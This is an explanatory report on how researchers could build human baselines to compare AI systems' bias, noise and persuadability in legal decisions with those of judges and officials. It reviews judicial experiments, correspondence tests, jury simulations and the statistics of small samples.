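# Human baselines for AI decision flaws when judges and officials cannot be tested

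## What would a human baseline for decision flaws have to measure?

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's performance. In law and public administration, these people are judges, asylum officers, benefits officials and others who decide cases. American courts already use statistical tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Man and Machine*, 2026). Large language models, AI systems that read and write text, are a newer option. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes proposals to use them as assistants to judges, and even to let them decide cases at first instance.

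Anyone considering whether to use an AI for decisions that judges or officials make will want to know whether it is more biased, more easily swayed or less consistent than the person who does the job now. Researchers can put the same case to a language model thousands of times, but they can seldom put it to judges. The target population is the group of decision-makers the comparison is about, such as serving trial judges in one country. When researchers cannot reach that group, they often test a substitute population, such as law students, and hope that the results apply to the target population.

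### The sympathetic defendant

A human baseline could help answer whether a defendant's sympathetic story sways a language model more than it sways a trial judge. There is already plenty of data on the models. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 language models play jurors of varying politics in 500 invented American criminal cases, which produced 432,000 decisions. Each simulated juror chose a verdict with and without a statement of about 15 sentences, in which the defendant pleaded justification, hardship or remorse. An expert had rated the severity of every possible charge from 0 (not guilty) to 15, so Wu could calculate how far the statement moved each verdict. On average, the statement lowered severity by 0.55 points with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and raised it by 0.59 points with Alibaba's Qwen3. Fifteen of the 20 models leaned towards harsher verdicts when the statement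 was included.

These results don't show whether a judge would have done better. Wu also asked 12 American laypeople to decide 25 of the cases, and the statement made their verdicts 0.29 points harsher on average. On the same cases, its effect on the models ranged from 0.50 points milder to 0.92 points harsher. Wu offers the human figure as a check on whether people and models reason alike, and doesn't claim that the twelve are representative. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) does compare a model with judges, but it covers only one old model and one simulated war-crimes appeal. Sympathy had influenced 31 US federal judges in an earlier experiment, but it did not influence OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same materials.

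### Bias, noise and persuadability

Bias is a systematic shift in decisions in one direction, caused by an irrelevant factor or by giving a relevant one the wrong weight. To measure the effect of an irrelevant factor, a researcher writes two versions of a case that differ only in that factor and takes the difference between the average decisions. If judges sentence a burglar to an average of 30 months in one version and 33 in the other, and only the burglar's nationality differs, the bias is 3 months.

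Most of the difficulty is in deciding which facts are "irrelevant", and researchers have to settle what the law allows to count before they test any person or AI. In one of Wu's cases, a woman who has stabbed her partner tells the jury that she is a mother, that he had threatened her for weeks and that he came at her with a bottle. The bottle bears on self-defence, so it is a good reason for the verdict to change. If the verdict changes because she is a mother, that looks like bias, at least on the question of guilt. At sentencing, a court may be entitled to consider her family.

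Noise is unwanted variation among decisions on the same case. If fifty judges sentence the same case, the standard deviation of their sentences (roughly, the typical distance from their average) measures it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the procedure, called a noise audit, to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. People who do interchangeable jobs all answer the same precise question about a realistic case, and the auditor examines the spread of their answers. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit found roughly 55%. Such a spread has several sources, including some people's general harshness and day-to-day changes in one person's judgments, which complicates any comparison with an AI.

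Persuadability is how far a decision moves in response to argument, advocacy or appeal, whether or not it ought to move. Only part of it is a flaw. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge whom no argument could move would deny the parties a real hearing, while a judge who always sided with the more convincing advocate would be deciding on the skill of the lawyers. They tested language models on 15 hard cases, all of them appeals on which the real judges had split. Four models of differing ability wrote the arguments, and 20 model set-ups decided between them. Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so a decider whom advocacy could not touch would let each advocate win about half the time. Their score for a pair of advocates is

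|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. An advocate who wins 75 trials out of 100 produces a score of 50/200, or 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. In the most lopsided pairings the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on which model was judging.

The persuadability score does not show how much of a model's response is a flaw, because it counts responses to better legal arguments and to better prose alike. Some tests do isolate a clear flaw. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared, which has no legal significance, the result changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. A low persuadability score does not guarantee independent judgement. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average persuadability when run with minimal reasoning, and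 it was also the model whose result changed in 58% of trials. It probably could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker and was answering more or less at random.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. On the 25 cases that Wu gave to laypeople, the defendant's statement shifted the verdicts of Meta's Llama 4 by only 0.04 points on average, yet 13.5% of those verdicts became milder and another 13.5% became harsher. About 13% of the laypeople's verdicts became milder and 17% became harsher. A baseline for persuadability therefore needs to measure the share of decisions that change as well as the average shift. It also needs a control, because some decisions would change on a second asking even without advocacy. When Suttle and Lillis ran their models repeatedly without any arguments, the models gave their most common answer between 71% and 97% of the time. Nobody has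 an equivalent figure for Wu's twelve laypeople.

### The error equation

Bias and noise combine in a formula that Kahneman called "completely trivial" and also extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias has a wider meaning in this equation. It is the average error, which is the difference between the average decision and the correct one, whatever the cause. Suppose the correct sentence in a case is 24 months.

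- Two judges give 16 and 36 months: bias 2, noise 10, mean squared error 2² + 10² = 104.
- An AI system, asked twice, gives 30 and 32 months: bias 7, noise 1, mean squared error 7² + 1² = 50.

The AI is more biased than the judges but has a smaller total error. That result depends on 24 months being the correct sentence. If the correct sentence was 18 months, the judges' total becomes 8² + 10² = 164 and the AI's becomes 13² + 1² = 170, so the ranking reverses. This dependence may be manageable for predictions, since a released defendant either reoffends or does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi contrast such outcomes with the legal correctness of an opinion or the right size of a damages award, which are intrinsically hard to measure. Squaring the errors also treats a sentence a year too long as exactly as bad as one a year too short, a value judgement that a criminal court might well reject.

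In the example, the noise figures of 10 and 1 stayed the same when the correct answer changed. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where a viewer can see how widely the holes scatter without seeing the bull's-eye.

Bias from an irrelevant fact can also be measured without knowing the correct sentence, but for a different reason. Because the fact is irrelevant, the correct sentence, T, is the same in both versions of the case. If the average sentences are Y₁ and Y₂, the average errors are Y₁ − T and Y₂ − T, and the difference between them is Y₁ − Y₂, which does not depend on T.

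Logic sometimes supplies a similar test. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, a paper from 2023, reports that *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023)

 caught GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long obsolete, in a paradox over bail: a suspect who had committed more crimes was sometimes more likely to get it. Nobody needs to know the right bail decision to see that something has gone wrong.

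These methods miss any error that is the same across all versions of a case and all deciders. If a court's judges were all too harsh by the same amount in every case, their decisions would show no noise and no bias from irrelevant facts.

### The AI's effect minus the human effect

The quantity that would answer the opening question is a difference:

D = E(AI) − E(human),

where E is the same measure of bias, noise or persuadability, taken on the same materials. With laypeople as the humans, Wu's figures give an example. The defendant's statement made Qwen3's verdicts 0.92 points harsher and the laypeople's 0.29 points harsher, so Qwen3 moved 0.63 points further. Put trial judges in the second place and the sum has no answer.

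Giving people and models "the same materials" includes matching whether they know their earlier answers. Wu's twelve participants gave a verdict, read the statement, and then decided again with their first answer in mind, but the models' prompt contained no earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis found that including the earlier answer can greatly change how often a model switches. They showed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a one-sided argument against the conclusion it had reached earlier. It switched in 11% of trials when the prompt left out its earlier answer and in 55% when the prompt included it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on a low reasoning setting, including the earlier answer lowered the rate from 19% to 6%.

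Judges at work also see things that no file contains. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as f(X), a function of recorded facts such as age and charges, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U is useful information missing from the record, such as an expression of remorse, and ε is distractions such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. A written test gives the judge and the machine the same X and removes most of U and ε, so the comparison is fair but measures only how judges decide from files.

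If the AI and human estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference, D, is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For example, if the standard error is 0.02 for the AI's effect and 0.20 for the human effect, the standard error of D is about 0.201. Running the AI ten thousand more times would barely change it.

### Which human?

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, includes no human pass rate, partly because such a rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. None of these has a standard setting. A baseline for courts also requires choosing whether "the human" is the average judge, the judge a litigant happens to draw, a panel or the whole institution.

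For a ministry that plans across thousands of cases, the average judge may be the right baseline, but a litigant's case is decided by one particular judge. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of American asylum cases, assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An AI could match the average admission rate exactly and still decide many cases differently than the assigned judge would have.

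The comparison also depends on whether judges sit alone or in panels. If n judges decide independently and the court averages their answers, the expected squared error falls to bias² + noise²/n. With the judges of the earlier example (bias 2, noise 10, correct sentence 24 months), a panel of three would have an error of 4 + 100/3, or about 37, compared with 104 for a single judge and 50 for the AI. The AI would therefore be more accurate than one judge but less accurate than the panel. Real panel members talk to each other and vote, so the gain is probably smaller, and a panel does not remove a bias that all its members share.

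The court system as a whole includes appeals, which can correct a mistake only if somebody appeals and the higher court notices it. Comparing a model alone with a court and its appeals would be unfair, since someone would presumably check the model in use too. Where the AI only advises, the comparison should be between judges with the tool and judges without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate this question from whether AI outperforms humans, because a tool can predict better than judges and still improve nothing if judges ignore it.

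### Standards for human baselines

Weak human baselines are a general problem in AI research. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used work on measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support robust comparisons, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite the same group on a related problem, which is that developers describe a model as "above human average" without defining which humans they mean.

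A team that cannot recruit judges can still follow good advice on design and reporting by fixing its materials in advance, naming its target population and publishing its methods. But it cannot run the baseline on judges, and a larger or better-run sample of students does not substitute for testing them.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but it also applies when judges and officials cannot be tested. Under the standard, developers with a human baseline should describe whom they recruited and how, how they elicited participants' performance, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers without one should explain why it was not feasible or appropriate, and provide and justify another comparison. Both requirements apply to an experiment on law students, because it is a human baseline for students and a substitute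 for the missing baseline for judges.

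## How far can serving judges and officials be tested directly?

Ideally, researchers would draw a large random sample of serving judges, give them all the same file, change one irrelevant detail for half of them and compare the decisions. *The Judge Variable* (2025), a paper on predicting judgments, considers such an experiment but uses computer models of individual judges instead, because recruiting real ones "has proven impractical". Judges tend to take offence at suggestions that their rulings are inconsistent or subjective. Some researchers have still managed to recruit judges. Most of their experiments take about a quarter of an hour and use short invented cases, but a few give judges most of an hour with a realistic file.

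### Ethical and legal obstacles

An experiment on real cases would deliberately treat some litigants worse. To measure how much a defendant's nationality affects bail, a court would have to give some judges false information about defendants, some of whom would stay in jail because of it. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of the experimental evidence, Engel (2022) warns that manipulating real cases may be ethically or politically impossible. At worst, researchers cannot have a true control group and can only compare one intervention with another.

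The harm could also reach people outside the case. Most people rarely deal with a court, and how they or their relatives feel treated on those few occasions strongly predicts whether they will obey the law when enforcement is unlikely. Engel considers this another reason to use hypothetical cases instead of real ones.

Secrecy laws stop researchers from studying real jury deliberations directly. In the United States, Congress made it a crime in 1956 to record or listen to a federal jury's deliberations, after University of Chicago researchers had recorded juries in Kansas with the court's permission but without the jurors' knowledge. In the United Kingdom, it is an offence to ask jurors what they said or how they voted during deliberations. Engel explains that confidentiality protects impartiality, because litigants who knew what had swayed a decision could more easily seek out a favourable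 court. Researchers therefore study mock juries, in which people eligible for jury service decide a simulated trial.

Since 2019, French law has barred anyone from reusing judges' names in published judgments to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how those judges work, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The ban appears to cover models like those in *The Judge Variable*, which learn from the past rulings of identified judges. French judges may still volunteer for anonymous tests on invented cases, but researchers who find no volunteers cannot instead compare named judges through their records.

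### Finding judges who will take part

Even lawful experiments need participants, and Spamann and Klöhn (2024) say in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that the difficulty of recruiting judges hampers the whole field.

In December 2025, a team at Northwestern University asked a random sample of 502 active US federal judges whether they used AI tools. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 112 of them (22%) answered. The sample included bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. But random selection only makes the results representative if the judges who answer resemble those who don't, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. About 62% of those who answered had used an AI tool in their work. If none of the other 390 had, the share for the whole sample would be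 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out.

Answering a questionnaire about software is also a small commitment for a judge. An hour-long test of their own impartiality could easily attract fewer volunteers.

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, two law professors and a federal magistrate judge, avoid the problem by testing judges at training events. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) describes their method. They accept invitations to speak at these events, and before the talk they ask the audience to fill in an anonymous questionnaire with three to five invented cases. Each judge gets a randomly chosen version of each case. The talk has a vague title, such as "judicial decision making", so the judges don't know what the researchers are looking for. Most of the talks are plenary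 sessions, so the audience isn't limited to judges interested in psychology.

Nearly all the judges take part, and usually only one or two in a session ask the researchers not to use their answers. The same team's *Blinking on the Bench* (2007) describes a 2006 conference in Florida where 295 circuit judges returned the questionnaire. Those who completed the section on reasoning made up nearly half of all the circuit judges in the state. The judges worked in silence for about fifteen minutes.

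This method produces large samples but short tests. A judge with fifteen minutes for several cases reads about a page on each, hears no argument and writes no judgment. The results also do not represent a country's judges as a whole, because they come only from the courts that invited the speakers.

### Errors of reasoning in short cases

In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five well-known reasoning errors and found all five. The judges appeared somewhat less prone than laypeople to two of them, framing and the inverse fallacy. In framing, people see the same choice differently depending on whether it is presented as a gain or a loss. The inverse fallacy confuses the chance of an accident given negligence with the chance of negligence given an accident.

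The problem for the inverse fallacy involved a barrel that fell on a passer-by at a warehouse. Workers there secured one barrel in 1,000 negligently. A negligently secured barrel had a 90% chance of breaking loose, compared with 1% for a safely secured one. The judges had to estimate how likely it was that negligence had caused the accident. Out of 100,000 barrels, 100 would be negligently secured and 90 of those would fall. Of the other 99,900, 999 would fall. The answer is therefore

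90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%.

About 40% of the judges correctly chose the lowest range, 0–25%, and about 40% chose the highest, 76–100%. Fewer than 20% of doctors had correctly answered a nearly identical medical problem.

The judges were also susceptible to anchoring, in which a number people have seen pulls their later estimates toward it. They read about a badly injured plaintiff and decided how much compensation to award. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because the claim was allegedly worth less than the court's $75,000 minimum. The claim was plainly worth more, and all but two of these judges rejected the request. Yet the 50 judges who had considered it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the 66 who had not considered it.

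To test hindsight bias, the researchers described a prisoner's lawsuit and told each judge one of three results of the appeal. The judges then said which result they would have thought most likely. If knowing the result made no difference, the shares of judges in each group who chose the result they had been told would add up to 100%, but they added up to 172%. Of the judges told that the appeal court had upheld the original decision, 81.5% chose that result, compared with 40.4% and 27.8% in the other two groups.

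Judges showed no clear hindsight bias in a later experiment by the same team. They read about a police officer who thought he smelled drugs in a parked car. Some judges decided whether to grant a search warrant. Others were told that the officer had already searched the boot and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon, and they decided whether the evidence was admissible. In the first group, 23.9% found sufficient grounds for the search, compared with 27.7% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Blinking on the Bench* suggests that the detailed rules on searches may have prompted the judges to reason more carefully. A baseline for hindsight bias would therefore depend on the task, since judges would look badly biased if tested on the prisoner's appeal but almost immune if tested on the car search.

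### Sympathy in short cases

Wistrich and colleagues tested whether sympathy affects judges' decisions in six experiments on more than 1,800 judges, and the sympathetic party did better in every one. The largest experiment concerned a Peruvian man who had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport. The judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. Half read that the man wanted to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. The other half read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it.

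The man's motive has nothing to do with whether he forged a document, but 44% of the judges ruled against the father and 60% against the man working for the cartel. New judges were about as susceptible as experienced ones. The gap was 13 points among new judges and 16 among experienced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The federal judges in this experiment also chose a sentence. Those who had found forgery gave the father an average of 5.2 months and the cartel's man 7.9 months. This second difference is not necessarily a flaw, because a sentencing judge should consider a defendant's background and motives. An AI that gave both men the same sentence would not be less biased than these judges for that reason alone, and it might be ignoring something the law requires it to consider.

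In another experiment, 138 judges from New York and Canada considered the case of a man caught with marijuana. The law allowed a defence if a doctor "has stated" under oath that the drug would help him, and he had obtained such a statement only after his arrest. The charge was dismissed by 84% of the judges when the man was described as a 55-year-old accountant dying of bone cancer, but by only 54% when he was described as an unemployed 19-year-old on probation who had occasional mild seizures.

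The gap in dismissal rates between the two men's cases was 30 points overall but only two points among Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials. These specialists dismissed the older man's case 76% of the time and the younger man's 74%. Only 36 of them answered, which is too few to conclude that specialists are immune to sympathy. A group that small could show a two-point gap even if the true gap were 25 points or more.

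### Longer tests with a realistic file

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The judges read briefs that concentrated on one easily understood point of law. The experiment used a 2 × 2 design to vary a weak precedent and the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics independently.

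The precedent had no detectable effect. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, however, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Law professors whom the researchers surveyed had expected precedent to matter more than the defendant did. So neither the judges' explanations nor the experts' predictions could have replaced the experiment. (The same materials later produced the opposite pattern in law students.)

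The 2016 paper reports 32 judges, but Spamann and Klöhn's later paper reports 31, as do Posner and Saran, who repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. The difference hardly affects the calculations below.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary car-accident case. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the analysis that gives the most striking result. They varied the law that applied, whether it was a precise rule or a flexible standard, and which party deserved sympathy. This time they found no evidence that sympathy had any effect.

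A 2019 draft by Klerman and Spamann reported weak evidence that the law affected decisions and stronger evidence that rules constrained judges more than standards did. By 2022, they described the evidence for both as "at best weak". Their finding on sympathy did not change.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) reports the largest test of this kind. The researchers gave a war-crimes appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, who had up to 55 minutes to rule on it and set a prison sentence. A computer randomly assigned each judge one of three precedents, a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant, and a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor. It also recorded which documents each judge opened. The precedents had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than those of the defendant's characteristics and the anchor. Judges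 in different countries used the documents differently and gave different reasons, but the researchers found no divide between common-law countries, where precedent is supposed to bind, and civil-law countries.

### How much a small sample can show

Suppose that N judges divide equally between two versions of a case and that about half of them decide each way. The standard error of the gap between the groups is

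√(0.25/(N/2) + 0.25/(N/2)) = 1/√N.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. With 31 judges, the standard error is 1/√31, or 18 percentage points, so the margin of error is 35 points and the true effect would have to be about 50 points. The margins narrow somewhat when most judges decide the same way.

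| Experiment | Judges | 95% margin (points) | Effect with an 80% chance of detection (points) | Sympathy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann and Klöhn, war-crimes appeal | 31 | 35 | 50 | 45 points |
| Klerman and Spamann, car accident | 61 | 25 | 36 | No evidence of one |
| Spamann et al., seven countries | 299 | 11 | 16 | Larger than the effect of precedent |
| Wistrich and colleagues, forged visa | 491 | 9 | 13 | 16 points |

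(In the forged-visa experiment, 508 judges took part and 491 gave a ruling.)

The war-crimes experiment is good evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much. The estimated effect was 45 percentage points with a margin of error of 35, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 points. That means sympathy could change as few as one decision in ten or as many as eight in ten.

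The estimate is also likely to be too high. With 31 judges, a gap has to be about 35 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 16 points, as in the forged-visa case, a study of this size would find a significant effect only about 14% of the time, and every significant estimate would be at least double the true effect. Significant results attract more attention than null ones, so readers are more likely to see the exaggerated estimates.

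The car-accident experiment is just as weak as evidence that sympathy has no effect. With 61 judges, it would miss a true effect of 16 points about three times in four. It also doesn't clearly contradict the earlier experiment. Even if its estimate was exactly zero, the two studies would differ by 45 points, with a margin of error of about 43. The cases differ too, and judges may care more about a war-crimes defendant's character than about a driver's.

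The margins are wider still for questions about how two factors interact. Klerman and Spamann asked whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. Answering this means measuring the law's effect separately in two half-sized groups and subtracting one effect from the other, which doubles the standard error. With 61 judges, the margin is about 50 points, so it is unsurprising that the evidence looked stronger in one version of the paper than in the next.

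Even 299 judges are too few for some purposes. If the seven countries contributed equally, each provided about 43 judges, and the margin of error for a single country is 30 points. A ministry in Brazil or Germany that wanted a baseline for its own judges would have little more evidence than the original war-crimes study provides about American judges. The pooled result is more precise, but it describes a mix of judges from seven countries that no court system employs.

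### Using one study as the baseline

Suppose an AI system is 5 percentage points more likely to decide for a sympathetic party, whichever set of materials it is given, and that researchers have run it enough times to make this figure almost exact. The comparison with judges then depends entirely on which human study supplies the baseline.

- With the war-crimes appeal, the AI moves 40 points less than the judges, and the range is 5 to 75 points less. The AI looks clearly better.
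- With the car accident, if the judges' effect was zero, the AI moves 5 points more, and the range is from 20 points less to 30 points more. The result is a draw.
- With the forged visa, the AI moves 11 points less, and the range is 2 to 20 points less. The AI looks slightly better.

Anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the right study, so a comparison that cites only one should explain why it left out the others. Averaging the results does not easily fix this, because each figure depends on how strong the study's story is as well as how easily the judges are swayed. The forged-visa case contrasts a desperate father with a cartel's hired man, which is about as sharp a contrast as one could write. A milder one would presumably have moved the judges less.

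In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) say that research on judges probably focuses too much on their failings, because scholars set out to show that judges are biased or political, and that this makes judges seem worse than they are. A human baseline taken from the published experiments would have the same bias, and would tend to make the AI look better by comparison. They also say that no study provides a usable estimate of how many cases are skewed by prejudice, politics or other misjudgement.

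Despite these problems, students and laypeople are not a better choice. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2025) argues that only fairly realistic experiments, above all those with real judges, plausibly tell us about real judging, and that laypeople mostly behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. Experiments with real judges are therefore the best evidence available, although their results are some of the least precise.

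Surveying more judges would reduce the margin of error, but getting it down to 5 points would take about 1,540 judges. At the Northwestern survey's response rate, researchers would have to approach about 6,900, far more than the US federal courts have.

### A trial with 1,559 judges

One experiment has reached that size. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a trial with 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts, about half of the country's trial judges. They built JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One group received the assistant and training in how to use it. Another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The control group received only the general course.

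The researchers had advantages that a study of bias would lack. Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024 and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. The judiciary was already preparing to introduce AI tools. A Supreme Court judge supported the project, and the national judicial academy helped develop the assistant and surveyed the judges. The trial offered judges help with their work rather than testing their fairness. Because it randomised the judges' tools and training, nobody had to mislead a judge about a litigant.

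Engel points out that a court authority in such a partnership may lose interest before researchers have enough data, or may find the most informative design too disruptive.

Mehmood and colleagues measured how much the judges used the assistant, what they asked it, how many cases the courts resolved, how often parties appealed and how well the judges wrote. Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. The estimates imply about 1,848 more resolved cases a year, a rise of 6.3%, in a district with the median share of these trained judges. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly.

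The trial provides much less evidence about bias. The researchers looked for gender and religious bias in the language of the judges' opinions, and found little evidence that the assistant had changed it. But a decision can be biased even if the language of the opinion is not. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character shifted the judges' decisions by 45 points, but their written reasons never mentioned it, so a search of those reasons would not have revealed the bias.

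Appeal rates are not a good substitute either, since a party who loses unfairly may lack the money to appeal or may not realise the decision was unfair. Because the Pakistani judges decided different cases, nobody can check whether two of them would have treated the same litigant alike. The trial was designed to test what happens when judges have an AI assistant, and it does not show how biased they were without one.

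The study could have shown that with little extra work, because the researchers already surveyed the judges before the trial began. They could have added one invented case to that survey and varied a single detail at random. If every judge had answered, the margin of error would have been about 5 points, compared with 9 points for the forged-visa experiment.

### Testing officials without their knowledge

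Officials who answer letters and emails from the public are easier to test, because a researcher can write to them. In a correspondence test, researchers send officials messages that are identical except for one detail, usually a name that suggests the sender's ethnicity, and compare the replies. The officials don't know they are taking part, so researchers don't have to recruit them, and the officials don't behave better than usual because they are being studied.

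Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller used this method in *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2015). They emailed more than 7,000 local election officials in 48 US states, using either Latino or non-Latino white names. Some emails asked what identification voters needed to bring. Officials were less likely to answer senders with Latino names, and the answers they sent them were of lower quality. With 7,000 emails, the margin of error for a difference in reply rates is about 2 percentage points, compared with 35 for 31 judges.

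Mia Costa's meta-analysis *How Responsive Are Political Elites?* (2017) combines the results of many experiments on how public officials respond to citizens. She found that members of ethnic minorities were less likely to receive a reply, and that elected officials were less likely to reply than unelected ones.

Researchers disagree about whether these tests are ethical. The officials have not consented, the senders do not exist, and the public pays for the time spent on replies. One email takes an official only a few minutes, but thousands of emails from many research teams add up, and real citizens may wait longer. Officials who learn about the practice may also start to ignore messages that look like tests, which would hurt the people the research is supposed to help. Defenders reply that answering the public is part of an official's job, that researchers normally publish only combined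 results, and that asking for consent would defeat the purpose, because officials who expect a test of discrimination will take care not to discriminate. The argument for deception is strongest when the emails are short and ask something the office answers every day, and when no other method would reveal the problem.

Where an AI system answers questions from the public, researchers could send it the same emails that officials received and compare the replies. This would provide a better-matched baseline than any of the experiments on judges, but only for helpfulness to people who write in. Whether officials reply to an email is weak evidence of how they would decide a benefits claim or an asylum application.

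The method can't be used to test judges' rulings. A fictitious lawsuit would require false statements to a court, often under oath, and a real litigant would have to wait while the judge dealt with it.

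## Do decisions in simulated cases match decisions in real ones?

Email tests work because the officials think the messages are real. In the experiments on judges' rulings, the participants know that the case is invented and that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of their answer. They may decide real cases differently. The transfer gap is the difference between an effect measured in a simulation, or in a substitute population, and the same effect in the target population at work:

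transfer gap = E(simulated) − E(real).

If sympathy shifted judges' decisions by 16 points in simulated cases and 10 points in real ones, the gap would be 6 points. For judges, the figure for real cases is usually missing, so the gap can't be calculated. But researchers have measured the gap for voters, employers and doctors, and jury researchers have argued about it for decades.

### How researchers build a simulated case

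A vignette is a short written case with details varied at random. To study how nationality affects citizenship decisions, a researcher lists the facts that decision-makers normally see, such as age, education and country of origin, with several possible values for each. A computer then randomly picks one value of each fact for every applicant. Turkish and Dutch applicants are therefore alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their rejection rates estimates the effect of origin. A conjoint experiment works the same way but presents the facts in a table, often with two applicants side by side.

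Mock jurors read a summary or transcript of a trial, or watch a recording, and give a verdict alone or after deliberating. The researcher changes one element, such as the defendant's race, for some of the jurors. Most mock trials are simpler than real ones. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, reviewed the 113 jury simulations published in *Law and Human Behavior* in its first 20 years. Of these, 65% used students as jurors, 55% used written materials, and only two used live actors. The share using students rose over the period.

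Simple materials are adequate for some studies. *Jury Simulation Goals* (2014) recommends tightly controlled experiments for developing theory and more realistic ones for describing how juries behave. A human baseline describes how people decide, so it needs the more realistic experiments.

### What a simulation leaves out

A one-page case probably exaggerates bias, because a detail such as a sick daughter takes up much of the page, when in a trial it would be one fact among hundreds. But a judge tired by a long file may rely more on first impressions. *Jurors of the Absurd?* (Bornstein and McCabe, 2005) cites an experiment in which prejudicial news coverage seemed to affect mock jurors about equally in simple and complex trials, so length may matter less than expected.

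Written materials also leave out faces, voices and clothes, so they should understate any bias these trigger. In one negligence case that Bornstein describes, mock jurors who watched videotaped testimony favoured the plaintiff more when there was one character witness than when there were several. The number of witnesses made no difference to mock jurors who watched someone read the same testimony aloud.

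Judges usually have to give reasons, which a higher court may read. People who must justify a decision tend to think about it more carefully, so an experiment that only asks judges to tick a box could overstate the bias in their real decisions. But the judges in the war-crimes experiment wrote reasons and still favoured the sympathetic defendant.

Because simulated decisions have no consequences, they could exaggerate or understate a bias. Participants may put in less effort and rely on irrelevant cues, which would inflate the bias. But participants who know they are being studied may also want to look fair, and they have nothing to lose by being fair to an invented person. This would shrink any bias they are ashamed of. That is a serious problem for tests of racial bias and probably a smaller one for tests of sympathy, because few people are embarrassed about pitying a dying man.

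### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss towns decided citizenship applications by referendum. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with a survey of 1,979 randomly sampled citizens from the same towns. The survey described invented applicants using the same seven facts as the leaflets.

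In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. The researchers randomly assigned survey participants to one of five formats, and later gave one of the formats to students and staff at a Zurich university. The table gives the average and largest gaps between each survey and the real votes across 21 effects.

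| Format | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Participants who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two applicants in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| The same, university sample | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

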